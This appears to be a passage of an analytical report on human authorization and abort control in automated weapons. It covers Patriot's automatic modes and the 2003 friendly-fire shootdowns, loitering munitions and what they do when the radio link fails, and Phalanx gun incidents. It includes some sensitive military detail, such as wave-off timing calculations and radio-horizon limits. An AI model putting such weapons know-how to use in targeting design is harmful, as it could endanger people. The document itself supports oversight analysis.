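| If nobody acts | Nothing launches | The missile launches |

The battalion can also start an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, its order appears as an alert in the battery's cabin, and the assistant there still has to press the button. If the battery is in automatic mode under centralized control, the battalion can engage automatically through it without needing the battery crew's consent.

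A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly fighters, where a track is much easier to misidentify. Hawley took part in early studies suggesting that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. He recalls that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it. The 1987 manual left the choice of mode to each unit's procedures.

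The Army came to favor automatic engagement because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onward let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because semi-automatic engagement was too slow. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) included the instruction "Fight in the automatic TBM engagement mode" (TBM stands for tactical ballistic missile). It also instructed higher controllers to manage by exception, which left them with a veto.

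The wording suggests a separate setting for ballistic missiles. A crew could presumably let the system fire at missiles automatically and still approve every shot at an aircraft. That would protect aircraft only if the software could tell them from missiles.

### Stopping a Patriot engagement

In semi-automatic mode, the crew prevents a shot by leaving the button alone. In automatic mode somebody has to act, and the 1987 manual describes several ways to do it:

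- Label the track as a friend. The operator's label overrides the software's, and the rest of the defense carries on.
- Set weapons hold. This ends automatic fire across the area it covers, against real threats as well.
- Drop the track. The radar will probably find the aircraft again if it is still searching there, so this may gain only a little time.
- Switch off the radar. The crew can do this from its consoles. It destroys any missiles in flight, and the battery loses all its tracks.

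The battalion can change a battery's weapons control status over the data link, and the battery's computer accepts the change automatically. A voice order takes longer because someone in the cabin has to hear it, find the right track and act. Only one of the Army's three stop orders, "hold fire," requires the crew to stop a missile already in flight.

According to Hawley, an operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. The older Patriot missiles depend on guidance from the ground until they hit. They radio back the signals they receive from the target, and the computer in the cabin calculates the steering. The PAC-3 missile, which the Army first used in combat in 2003, has its own seeker for the last part of the flight. The 1987 manual predates the PAC-3, so it can't be used to determine how switching off the radar would affect that missile.

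### Launcher readiness as a form of authorization

A launcher also has to be ready, which matters as much as the mode. Soldiers finish preparing a launcher by turning a key-type switch from local to remote control. (This is probably the key that General Caine described at Al Udeid.) The soldiers then have one minute to get at least 90 meters away. From then on, the crew in the cabin controls the launcher and can keep it in standby or bring it to ready.

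| Mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing launches | The system waits for the engage button |
| Automatic | Nothing launches | The system fires at an eligible target |

A launcher in standby cannot fire. When the system is in automatic mode and a target is already in the queue, bringing a launcher to ready is the last human action before the missile launches, so it authorizes the engagement regardless of what the person who gave the order intended. In semi-automatic mode, the same order only prepares the launcher. A listener cannot tell from the order's wording which of the two will happen.

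Commanders in Iraq adopted standby as a precaution after the first of the 2003 shootdowns, according to Hawley. They wanted a second look at each target but kept the speed of the automatic mode.

### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and was flying at the published speeds and heights.

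The battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF and got no answer. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense.

Patriot's software had labeled the track an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for that label covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label, but the Tornado's IFF was faulty. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew had no way of knowing that theirs had failed.

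Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but it may not have mattered much because a power failure in the Tornado's IFF could have stopped the aircraft from sending either code.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, and the battery could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

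The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited. The inquiry concluded that the software would likely have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. U.S. Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

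The battery's mode is uncertain. Bertuccelli noted that both 2003 shootdowns are believed to have happened in automatic mode. The British inquiry does not name the mode, but it had witness statements from both countries and described a crew that decided to fire and launched the missile. If the inquiry's account is right, the crew consented on false information, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did, but in Kuwait the computer produced the false information.

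### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake. The pilot was looking for Iraqi air defenses when the plane detected a ground radar tracking it. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, and damaged the radar of a Patriot battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) dates the incident to March 24 and Bertuccelli to March 25.

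Nobody was hurt in the attack, which the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the U.S. Secretary of Defense, attributed to a belief that the battery was an enemy missile site. F-16 pilots had reason to be nervous about their own side's radars. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one pilot who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad to have one fewer radar aimed at American jets.

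StrategyPage adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't mention this, so the claim needs better evidence. If true, the battery could have fired for some time with nobody at the console to stop it.

### The Navy F/A-18

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command center. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at both batteries and at the center mistook the jet for that missile. White saw the Patriot missile coming and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art, but was killed.

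Two batteries reporting the same thing looks like confirmation. It would be much weaker evidence if they shared the same fault. Hawley says that the missile track was false and that investigators later put it down to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review that neighboring batteries had picked up each other's radar signals, producing false targets that the system then matched with real aircraft. That was a hypothesis, but it fits the general problem. CBS-11 reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. (It also reported that both downed aircraft had appeared as ballistic missiles, which the British inquiry contradicts for the Tornado.)

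The launchers were in standby, and the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the PAC-3's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

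Central Command's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, independently supports part of this account. It states that the command center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". But it also states that the center's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which sounds more like a decision to fire than a wish to get ready. The evidence for the director's intention and the automatic launch comes mainly from Hawley. He was well placed to know, since his laboratory studied the shootdowns for the Army and he discussed them with the officer who led the Army's inquiry.

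The two readings lead to different remedies. Putting the batteries in semi-automatic mode would probably have changed little if the director wanted to fire, because their operators also believed the missile was real. If the director only wanted to prepare, semi-automatic mode would have left one more decision before launch. A clearer order might have done the same, for instance one that had to name the mode, as in "ready, automatic, will fire".

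The Army's inquiry held that there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the director for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also says the crew did not know it was shooting at an aircraft. To abort the engagement, someone would have had to doubt a track that three groups of operators had just accepted, and do so during the missile's short flight.

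### What the Defense Science Board found

Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Any judgment of the automatic mode has to include this result as well as the loss of the two aircraft.

The Board also noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. Its role was to stop ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot shot down both aircraft after its software misclassified each as one of these types of missile. The rules for identifying hostile aircraft gave them little protection because the crews were by then applying the rules for missiles.

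The Board named three shortfalls:

1. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
2. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share a common picture of the sky. Commanders tended to assume that they did. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak.
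3. Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack. They did not suit a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to 1.

It recommended repairing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, improving the links between the air defense systems, and changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control over major actions. It projected that Patriot would gradually turn into MEADS by about 2015. MEADS was a planned successor whose batteries would have three radars with all-round coverage.

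### What changed afterwards

The Air Force's quickest response to the loss of the F/A-18 was to take away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and require its own specific approval for every shot. Trench Art reports that commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes. These measures would have made a third mistaken launch much less likely, but they also left Patriot unable to do much of its job, because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restrictions' effect on missile defense remained unknown.

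Some of the lasting changes followed the Board's advice. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight of engagement decisions to the chain of command, accepted that the system can be wrong, and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now taught crews to question and check the system's labels. The Air Force still held engagement authority for Patriot shots.

Other changes fell short. The Army had not lengthened training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. This is one reason Hawley doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. In tests of new Patriot software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when testers departed from the script. Hawley's account gives much less evidence of the new software and displays the Board had wanted.

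The British inquiry's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations in 2004. American forces have since moved from Mode 4 to Mode 5, which still depends on working equipment at both ends, as the *Gettysburg* incident showed in 2024.

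The move to MEADS did not happen on the Board's schedule, and U.S. crews were still defending Al Udeid with Patriot in June 2025. In his account of the attack, General Caine did not say whether the lieutenant in the control vehicle approved each shot or let the automatic mode fire. If the Air Force still had to authorize engagements, it must have given permission beforehand or within the roughly two minutes the crew had. If it gave permission beforehand, the last decisions anyone had to make before launch were the crew's choices of which mode to use and when to bring the launchers to ready.

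## Loitering munitions: operator consent over a radio link

A Patriot crew has to decide almost everything before launch, whereas the operator of a loitering munition can launch first, choose the target later from the munition's video, and call off the attack during the dive. The commands to attack and to abort both travel over a radio link, which distance, hills or enemy jamming can break. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the munition will do if the link is lost.

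### One attack with a Switchblade

The Switchblade 300 is a 1.7 kg propeller-driven drone that carries a warhead and launches from a tube that fits in a rucksack. Its American manufacturer, AeroVironment, also makes a larger version, the Switchblade 600, for use against armor. The U.S. Army described the kind of weapon it wanted in two notices to industry, the *Request for Information for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Munition System (LMAMS)* (2013) and the *Request for Information (RFI) for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System (LMAMS)* (2019).

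An attack begins when the operator enters a heading, a landmark or coordinates. The Army wanted the target positively identified before launch by the operator, another observer or a separate sensor. One person can set up and launch the munition in less than two minutes, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025). The munition then flies to the area and circles. The Army called this stage "autonomous flight" in 2013 and "man-in-the-loop flight" in 2019, although the steps it described hardly changed.

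The operator searches the video and may find a better target than the expected one. When the operator taps the chosen target on a tablet, software starts tracking it. Arming is a separate command in the Army's notices, so tapping a target does not necessarily authorize an attack on it. AeroVironment (2020) describes a required arming sequence in which a person confirms the target.

Once the operator commits the munition, it dives. The Army required that it need no further input after the operator has selected a target in this last phase. The operator therefore consents to the choice of target and the start of the dive, and during the dive can only abort the attack.

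To veto an attack, the operator sends a wave-off command, which makes the munition resume circling. The operator can then send it against the same target or a different one.

### The last moment for a wave-off

AeroVironment advertises that an operator can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". The Army's technical requirements of January 2022, which GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* reproduces, give the figure as 4 seconds before impact. *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Miralles, 2015), an AeroVironment patent, describes designs in which the abort command must arrive at least 2 seconds before the munition's closest approach to the target. The operator's reaction adds 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so the patent suggests that deciding 3 seconds beforehand may be early enough. The patent covers possible designs, and the Switchblades in service may have other limits.

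The limit exists because pulling up takes height. A guided bomb can't climb at all, so it has to land somewhere inside a cone that narrows as it falls. A munition with wings and a motor can escape if it starts early enough. If it keeps a constant speed and turns along a circular arc, it has to start turning this long before impact just to skim the ground:

*time = (speed ÷ turning acceleration) × tan(dive angle ÷ 2)*

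The Switchblade 300's top speed is about 45 meters per second. Miralles gives an acceleration of 2 to 2.5 times that of gravity for the last possible point of abort, and the lower figure is about 20 meters per second squared. At that speed and the lower acceleration, the munition must start pulling up at least 0.9 seconds before impact in a 45-degree dive and 1.9 seconds before impact in an 80-degree dive. The abort has to come earlier still because the controls take time to respond and the munition has to clear people and trees. Operators can choose among three attack angles, and choosing a steep one may shorten the time they have to stop the attack by up to a second.

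An operator can use the remaining seconds only after seeing a reason to. As a minimum, the Army wanted the operator of a munition 100 meters up to recognize people 250 meters away in clear daylight, and a vehicle 200 meters away at night. Its goal for people in daylight was 500 meters. Dividing these distances by the munition's speed and subtracting the 4 seconds gives the time in which an operator could notice something new and still wave off:

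| What the operator recognizes | Distance | Time left at 28 m/s (cruise) | Time left at 45 m/s (top speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle at night, minimum | 200 m | 3.1 s | 0.5 s |
| A person by day, minimum | 250 m | 4.9 s | 1.6 s |
| A person by day, goal | 500 m | 13.8 s | 7.2 s |

When the munition is flying at top speed, an operator who first makes out a person at 250 meters has 1.6 seconds, and reacting may take nearly all of that time. Any video delay shortens it further. Telling a soldier from a farmer is harder than making out a person, so an operator who needs to do so may have even less time.

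These are minimum requirements, and the cameras in current models may be much better. The operator has also usually watched the target while the munition circled. The short times matter most when something changes late, for example if a child steps out of a doorway.

### After a wave-off

The Army required the munition to disarm automatically when the operator waves off an attack, so a second attack presumably needs a new arming command. In Miralles's designs, the munition then returns to its earlier circle or to the point where it began the dive, from which its camera can find the target again. An operator could also start a dive just to get a closer look and then break it off. The software could break off a dive without a command if the picture changed abruptly, for example when a smoke screen or a helicopter came between the munition and the target.

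After a wave-off, the munition is still in the air and has to come down somewhere. The latest Switchblade 300 can circle for about 20 minutes and can't be recovered, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, but the operator can destroy it in flight if the battery is running out. The Army required a destruct command and listed recovery only as a goal. An operator with a minute of battery left and only a doubtful target has to either attack it or waste the weapon. A Patriot crew that holds its fire doesn't face that pressure, because its missile stays in the launcher.

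### Harop and Harpy

The pressure is weaker with the Harop, which can stay in the air for nine hours according to *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). An IAI press release describes a control shelter from which operators choose when to attack and can abort the attack in real time. ArmsNet, an anonymous weapons database, adds that after an abort, the Harop circles until the operator restarts the attack. That is plausible, but the brochure confirms only that an operator can abort.

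The brochure also describes the Harop as able to search an area without prior intelligence, identify targets and plan its own attack route. An operator who approves a target that software has found still gives consent, but may know less about the target than one who found it by watching the video.

An older IAI weapon, the Harpy, attacks without that approval. It homes on the signals of enemy radars, an ability that Just Security dates to the early 1990s. A company release in Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications* calls the Harpy "autonomous" and the Harop "man-in-the-loop". The people who launch a Harpy authorize the attack before it has found a radar, so they approve a description rather than a particular target, much as operators do when they activate an Aegis doctrine statement.

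There are good arguments for leaving the operator out here. A radar signal is easier to recognize than a shape on video, few civilians run air-defense radars, and an enemy can't stop the attack by jamming the operator's radio link. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, and friendly forces have radars too. In 2003, an American pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired on it. With nobody watching the attack, there is even less chance of noticing such a mistake.

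IAI later combined the two designs in the Mini Harpy, which has a camera and can lock on to radar signals. Janes quotes the company as promising that operators have control "up to the last moment" and can stop the attack at any stage. Radar homing therefore doesn't rule out an operator veto, as long as the munition has a radio link.

### When the link fails

An enemy can jam the radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Even without jamming, hills and trees can block the signal as the munition dives, which is when the operator most needs the link.

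Over a long distance, the curve of the earth also blocks the radio link. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025) lists a range of 60 km and a top speed of 51 meters per second for the newest Switchblade 600. By the formula for a ship's radar horizon, an operator with an antenna 2 meters high loses radio line of sight to a munition 60 km away when it drops below about 170 meters. In a 45-degree dive at top speed, that happens nearly 5 seconds before impact, so the operator would lose contact before the 4-second mark that the Army set for the smaller missile. AeroVironment supplies a mast to raise the antenna, which helps, and also offers a relay and a way to hand over control in flight.

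Designers can choose among several defaults for a lost link:

| Default | What happens to the attack | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The munition hits the target that the operator marked | Nobody can stop it if people arrive or the software follows the wrong object |
| Circle or climb | The attack pauses until an operator regains contact | The target escapes, and an armed drone stays overhead while its battery drains |
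| Return | The attack ends and the munition flies back | The munition needs a way to navigate and land, and it carries a warhead toward its own side |
| Self-destruct | The attack ends and the munition is lost | Debris falls wherever the link happened to fail |

Miralles describes two things the munition could do when the link is lost. It could climb until it regains a line of sight to the operator and then send the images it stored in the meantime, or it could complete the attack without further input. AeroVironment's 2025 data sheets and IAI's brochure do not specify what the Switchblade and the Harop do by default, but Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection.

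If the munition continues its attack after the link fails, the operator can no longer withdraw approval. Under the other three defaults, an attack succeeds only if a person stays in contact until the last seconds. That preserves the operator's ability to abort, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. Armies that keep losing munitions this way have a strong incentive to let them continue. Whoever sets that default, whether an engineer at the factory or a commander before the mission, then makes part of the decision to attack.

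If an operator starts a dive only for a closer look and the link fails, a munition that continues by default will hit whatever the operator was looking at. Leaving it unarmed until the operator decides to attack would prevent an explosion.

A designer could make a munition circle if it loses contact before the operator marks a target and continue if it loses contact afterward. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive made a similar distinction by barring semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact.

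Even with that safeguard, how long a munition flies without contact with its operator depends on its speed and its distance from the target when the link drops. A munition that loses its link 300 meters from a marked truck and flies at 45 meters per second is out of contact for about 7 seconds. At 2 km and 28 meters per second, it is out of contact for 71 seconds. By then the truck may have driven into a village, or the software may have started following a similar truck.

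### Software that finishes attacks in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made lost radio links a common problem. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the link as the critical weakness of today's drones. When electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it, most drones fall or drift off course. One remedy is for an operator to mark a target and onboard software to complete the attack.

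Ukraine used drones with this ability in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course after losing the signal, identify and prioritize targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. If a drone can rank the targets within a group, the operator's approval is broader than tapping on one truck, because it covers the whole group and leaves the choice of individual aircraft at least partly to software.

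It is much harder to establish how often software finishes attacks. CSIS, an independent observer, estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, but that figure includes drones that people steer all the way to the target. CSIS also writes that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. A typical strike still takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides on the engagement. Neither CSIS nor Just Security gives the number of attacks that software finished, the distance at which it took over, or the share that hit the marked target.

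Accounts of drones that need no marked target are less consistent. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, yet it also calls a Russian drone, the V2U, "fully autonomous" and says Russia is already fielding such systems in Ukraine. Perhaps the V2U can attack by itself under some conditions but not reliably. Just Security relies on Ukrainian intelligence when it describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence has good reason to study the drone closely, but it belongs to one side in the war.

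In *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025), an AeroVironment executive said that the company had delivered thousands of Switchblades over 13 years and that they had been used in hundreds of combat engagements. Those totals do not show how many attacks continued after the radio link was lost or how many ended in a wave-off.

AeroVironment's newer products rely more on software. The company says the Switchblade 600 Block 2 can detect and classify vehicles, aircraft and ships autonomously. It still has a wave-off command, but the data sheet does not specify whether an operator must approve each target the software finds. Another AeroVironment drone, the Red Dragon, needs less contact with its operator. In TWZ's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*, a company representative describes limited interaction at critical moments of a mission, though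 an operator can still redirect the drone to another target.

A success rate for such weapons would have to distinguish hits on the object the operator marked from hits on anything else. If the software loses the marked truck behind some trees and locks on to the next one, the attack may count as a success in a tally of all hits, even though it missed the marked truck and may have been an unintended engagement.

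### Kargu-2 in Libya

The claim that a drone had already hunted people without human control goes back to a short passage by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating violations of the arms embargo during the civil war. In March 2020, forces of the Tripoli government, backed by Turkey, began an offensive against those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

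The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. According to an article reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online casebook, an operator can fly it by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied the drone could carry out autonomous strikes. STM had an interest in denying this, so its denial is weak evidence.

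The panel's wording is a better reason for doubt. It says that drones "or" autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, so the attackers may have been ordinary remotely piloted drones. The passage describes how the weapons were programmed, but it doesn't identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. A munition also needs no data connection to finish an attack on a marked target. The word "find" is the strongest evidence for the autonomous reading, because it suggests that the weapon itself searches for targets. But the panel also lists a Harpy, which finds its own targets by design, among the weapons delivered to the same side, and the word may partly refer to that weapon.

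The passage also does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed people. The article in the ICRC casebook says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's text those words refer to the Pantsir air defense systems protecting those forces.

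None of this rules out an autonomous attack. To show that one happened, investigators would need evidence from a particular strike, such as the drone's settings, its video or testimony from the person who launched it. But a drone attacking without a data link sends no video to the operator, and the explosion is likely to destroy any data stored on board.

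## Counter-drone systems and close-in guns

The last chance to stop a drone or missile comes when it is within a few kilometers of a ship or base, where people have the least time to decide. The U.S. Navy therefore uses Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search, track and fire by itself. Newer counter-drone systems often require an operator to approve each shot, but this stops working when many drones arrive together.

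### How Phalanx fires and how it stops

Phalanx carries its radars, computer and six-barreled 20 mm gun on a single mount. The Navy developed it in the late 1970s to hit cruise missiles that got past a ship's other defenses. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says the system is automated because it has to respond faster than a person can. During a burst, the radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the rate of fire as 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 50 to 75 a second.

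In automatic mode, the Phalanx's computer selects a threat, fires and assesses whether the target is destroyed, while the operator can only veto. In manual mode, the computer still finds the threat and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. TWZ's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* counts three modes because it distinguishes a semi-automatic mode, which needs approval, from a fully manual one. As the title suggests, the gun can swing to follow an airliner without firing at it.

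The tactical action officer may be the one who chooses the mode. According to *Division Officer Training*, a Navy training text, captains designate these officers in writing and usually authorize them to release weapons.

A hold-fire control lets the operator break off an engagement, either from a panel near the gun or from the ship's combat information center. The operator has little time to use it before the gun fires. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* reports that one older version, in automatic mode, ranked the first six threats at about 9.1 km and engaged at 3.6 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers that distance in 18 seconds, and one flying at 900 meters per second covers it in 6. Once firing begins, the gun fires another 50 to 75 rounds for each second the operator delays, and those rounds cannot be recalled.

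The operator may also have information that the computer lacks. Phalanx has no IFF of its own and assesses a contact mainly by its movement, such as its speed and whether it is approaching. The later Block 1B added an infrared camera and control stations where operators can look at a target before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX.

Some captains have therefore preferred manual mode. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. According to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel said the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at non-hostile, low-flying aircraft. He also said there had been no time to switch it to automatic.

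Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times article *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, but apparently did not. If they were right, the crew never received the alert that manual mode relies on to tell them there is a threat and that they need to authorize the gun to fire.

### The burst that hit USS Missouri

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles from the battleship USS *Missouri*, which was shelling Iraqi positions. *Missouri* fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips that can draw a missile away from a ship. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. All but one bounced off, and the other went through thin metal and a guest cabin.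 Nobody was hurt.

Accounts of the cause differ. GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a Pentagon investigation into exposure to depleted uranium, places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down an Iraqi missile. It attributes the burst to a malfunction that occurred "for some reason". TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. In this account, another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and mistakenly warned of a missile. *Missouri* responded by launching chaff, which fell between the two American ships.

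TWZ's version seems more likely because it accounts for both alarms that day and explains why *Jarrett*'s gun did not fire during the first, when the missile was out of its range. GulfLINK covers the whole episode in one paragraph and focuses mainly on the ammunition. But neither account explains why the computer treated drifting chaff as a threat, so a fault in the gun remains possible.

An operator would have needed to press hold-fire before a very short burst ended. Blocking fire in *Missouri*'s direction beforehand would have been more reliable, but it would have left a gap in *Jarrett*'s defenses that the crew would have had to move as the ships moved.

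### The plane that towed the target

On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a U.S. Navy A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for gunnery practice west of Hawaii. The ship's Phalanx hit the plane instead of the target. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them.

After Japanese forces accidentally shot down a U.S. Navy plane in 1996, a Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The Japanese inquiry later blamed two officers. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the gunnery officer ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake. National Security Journal, a weaker source, adds that the gun was in manual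 control and that the plane was still within range. Its account fits the inquiry's finding that an officer gave the order.

How avoidable the mistake was depends partly on the length of the tow cable. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defense official said 100 meters. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target trailed the plane by about 23 seconds on the American figure and about half a second on the Japanese one. The American figure is more plausible, since few pilots would agree to tow a live-fire target at 100 meters. If it is right, waiting less than half a minute to fire would have saved the aircraft.

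Manual mode would probably have prevented the burst at *Missouri* if the operator had recognized the chaff. It did not stop the gun on *Yugiri* from firing, because the person who had to approve the shot did so before checking what the gun was pointing at.

### Phalanx on land

The U.S. Army mounts the same gun on a trailer to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, and also uses it against drones. The Army first sent the gun to Iraq in 2005.

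Mortar rounds, like ballistic missiles, are easy to identify by their path. Drones are harder to identify because they may fly at the speed of a bird or a light aircraft, turn back, hover, and look exactly like the base's own drones.

### From several sensors to one button

Military forces first bought counter-drone equipment piecemeal. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its strategy for small drones that this produced "many non-integrated, redundant solutions". Newer systems link sensors and weapons through shared command software. Designs vary, but an engagement might run like this:

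1. A radar detects something small and slow 5 km out. A radio receiver picks up a control signal from the same direction.
2. The software joins the two reports into one track. Without this step, the operator might see two drones where there is one.
3. A camera turns toward the track. The operator looks for a payload and checks whether any friendly drone should be there.
4. The software ranks the track against others and suggests a weapon that can reach it in time.
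5. The operator approves, picks another weapon or refuses.
6. The weapon engages, and the sensors show whether the drone is still coming.

The choice of weapon affects what an operator can still undo.

| Weapon | How the operator stops it | What stopping cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Switches off the transmitter | Any crash or interference it has already caused |
| Gun | Ceases fire | Rounds already in the air |
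| Laser | Switches off the beam before it burns through | Damage already done, to the drone or to anything behind it |
| Interceptor | Recalls or destroys it, if the design allows | The time lost, and debris if the operator destroys it |

Although jamming seems the mildest option, it can disrupt the radars, communications and GPS of passing airliners, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*. It works on drones that their pilots still control, but has no effect on a drone that needs no radio link, such as one that uses onboard software to finish its attack.

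### Sights that hold back a shot and interceptors that come back

Some rifles now have sights that time the shot. With SMASH, a family of sights from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, a soldier marks a drone in the sight and squeezes the trigger. The sight's computer then holds the shot until the barrel points where the bullet should meet the target. If the barrel never lines up, the rifle doesn't fire. The soldier can abort by letting go of the trigger. U.S. Air Force security troops practiced with the SMASH 2000L in Wyoming in May 2026 on balloons hung from a drone, according to the caption of a photograph that Vincent reproduces.

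A shot therefore needs both the soldier's consent and the computer's calculation that it will hit. This saves ammunition and keeps stray bullets from flying over a base. But the computer calculates only whether the bullet will hit, so if the soldier mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one, the sight makes that shot more accurate too.

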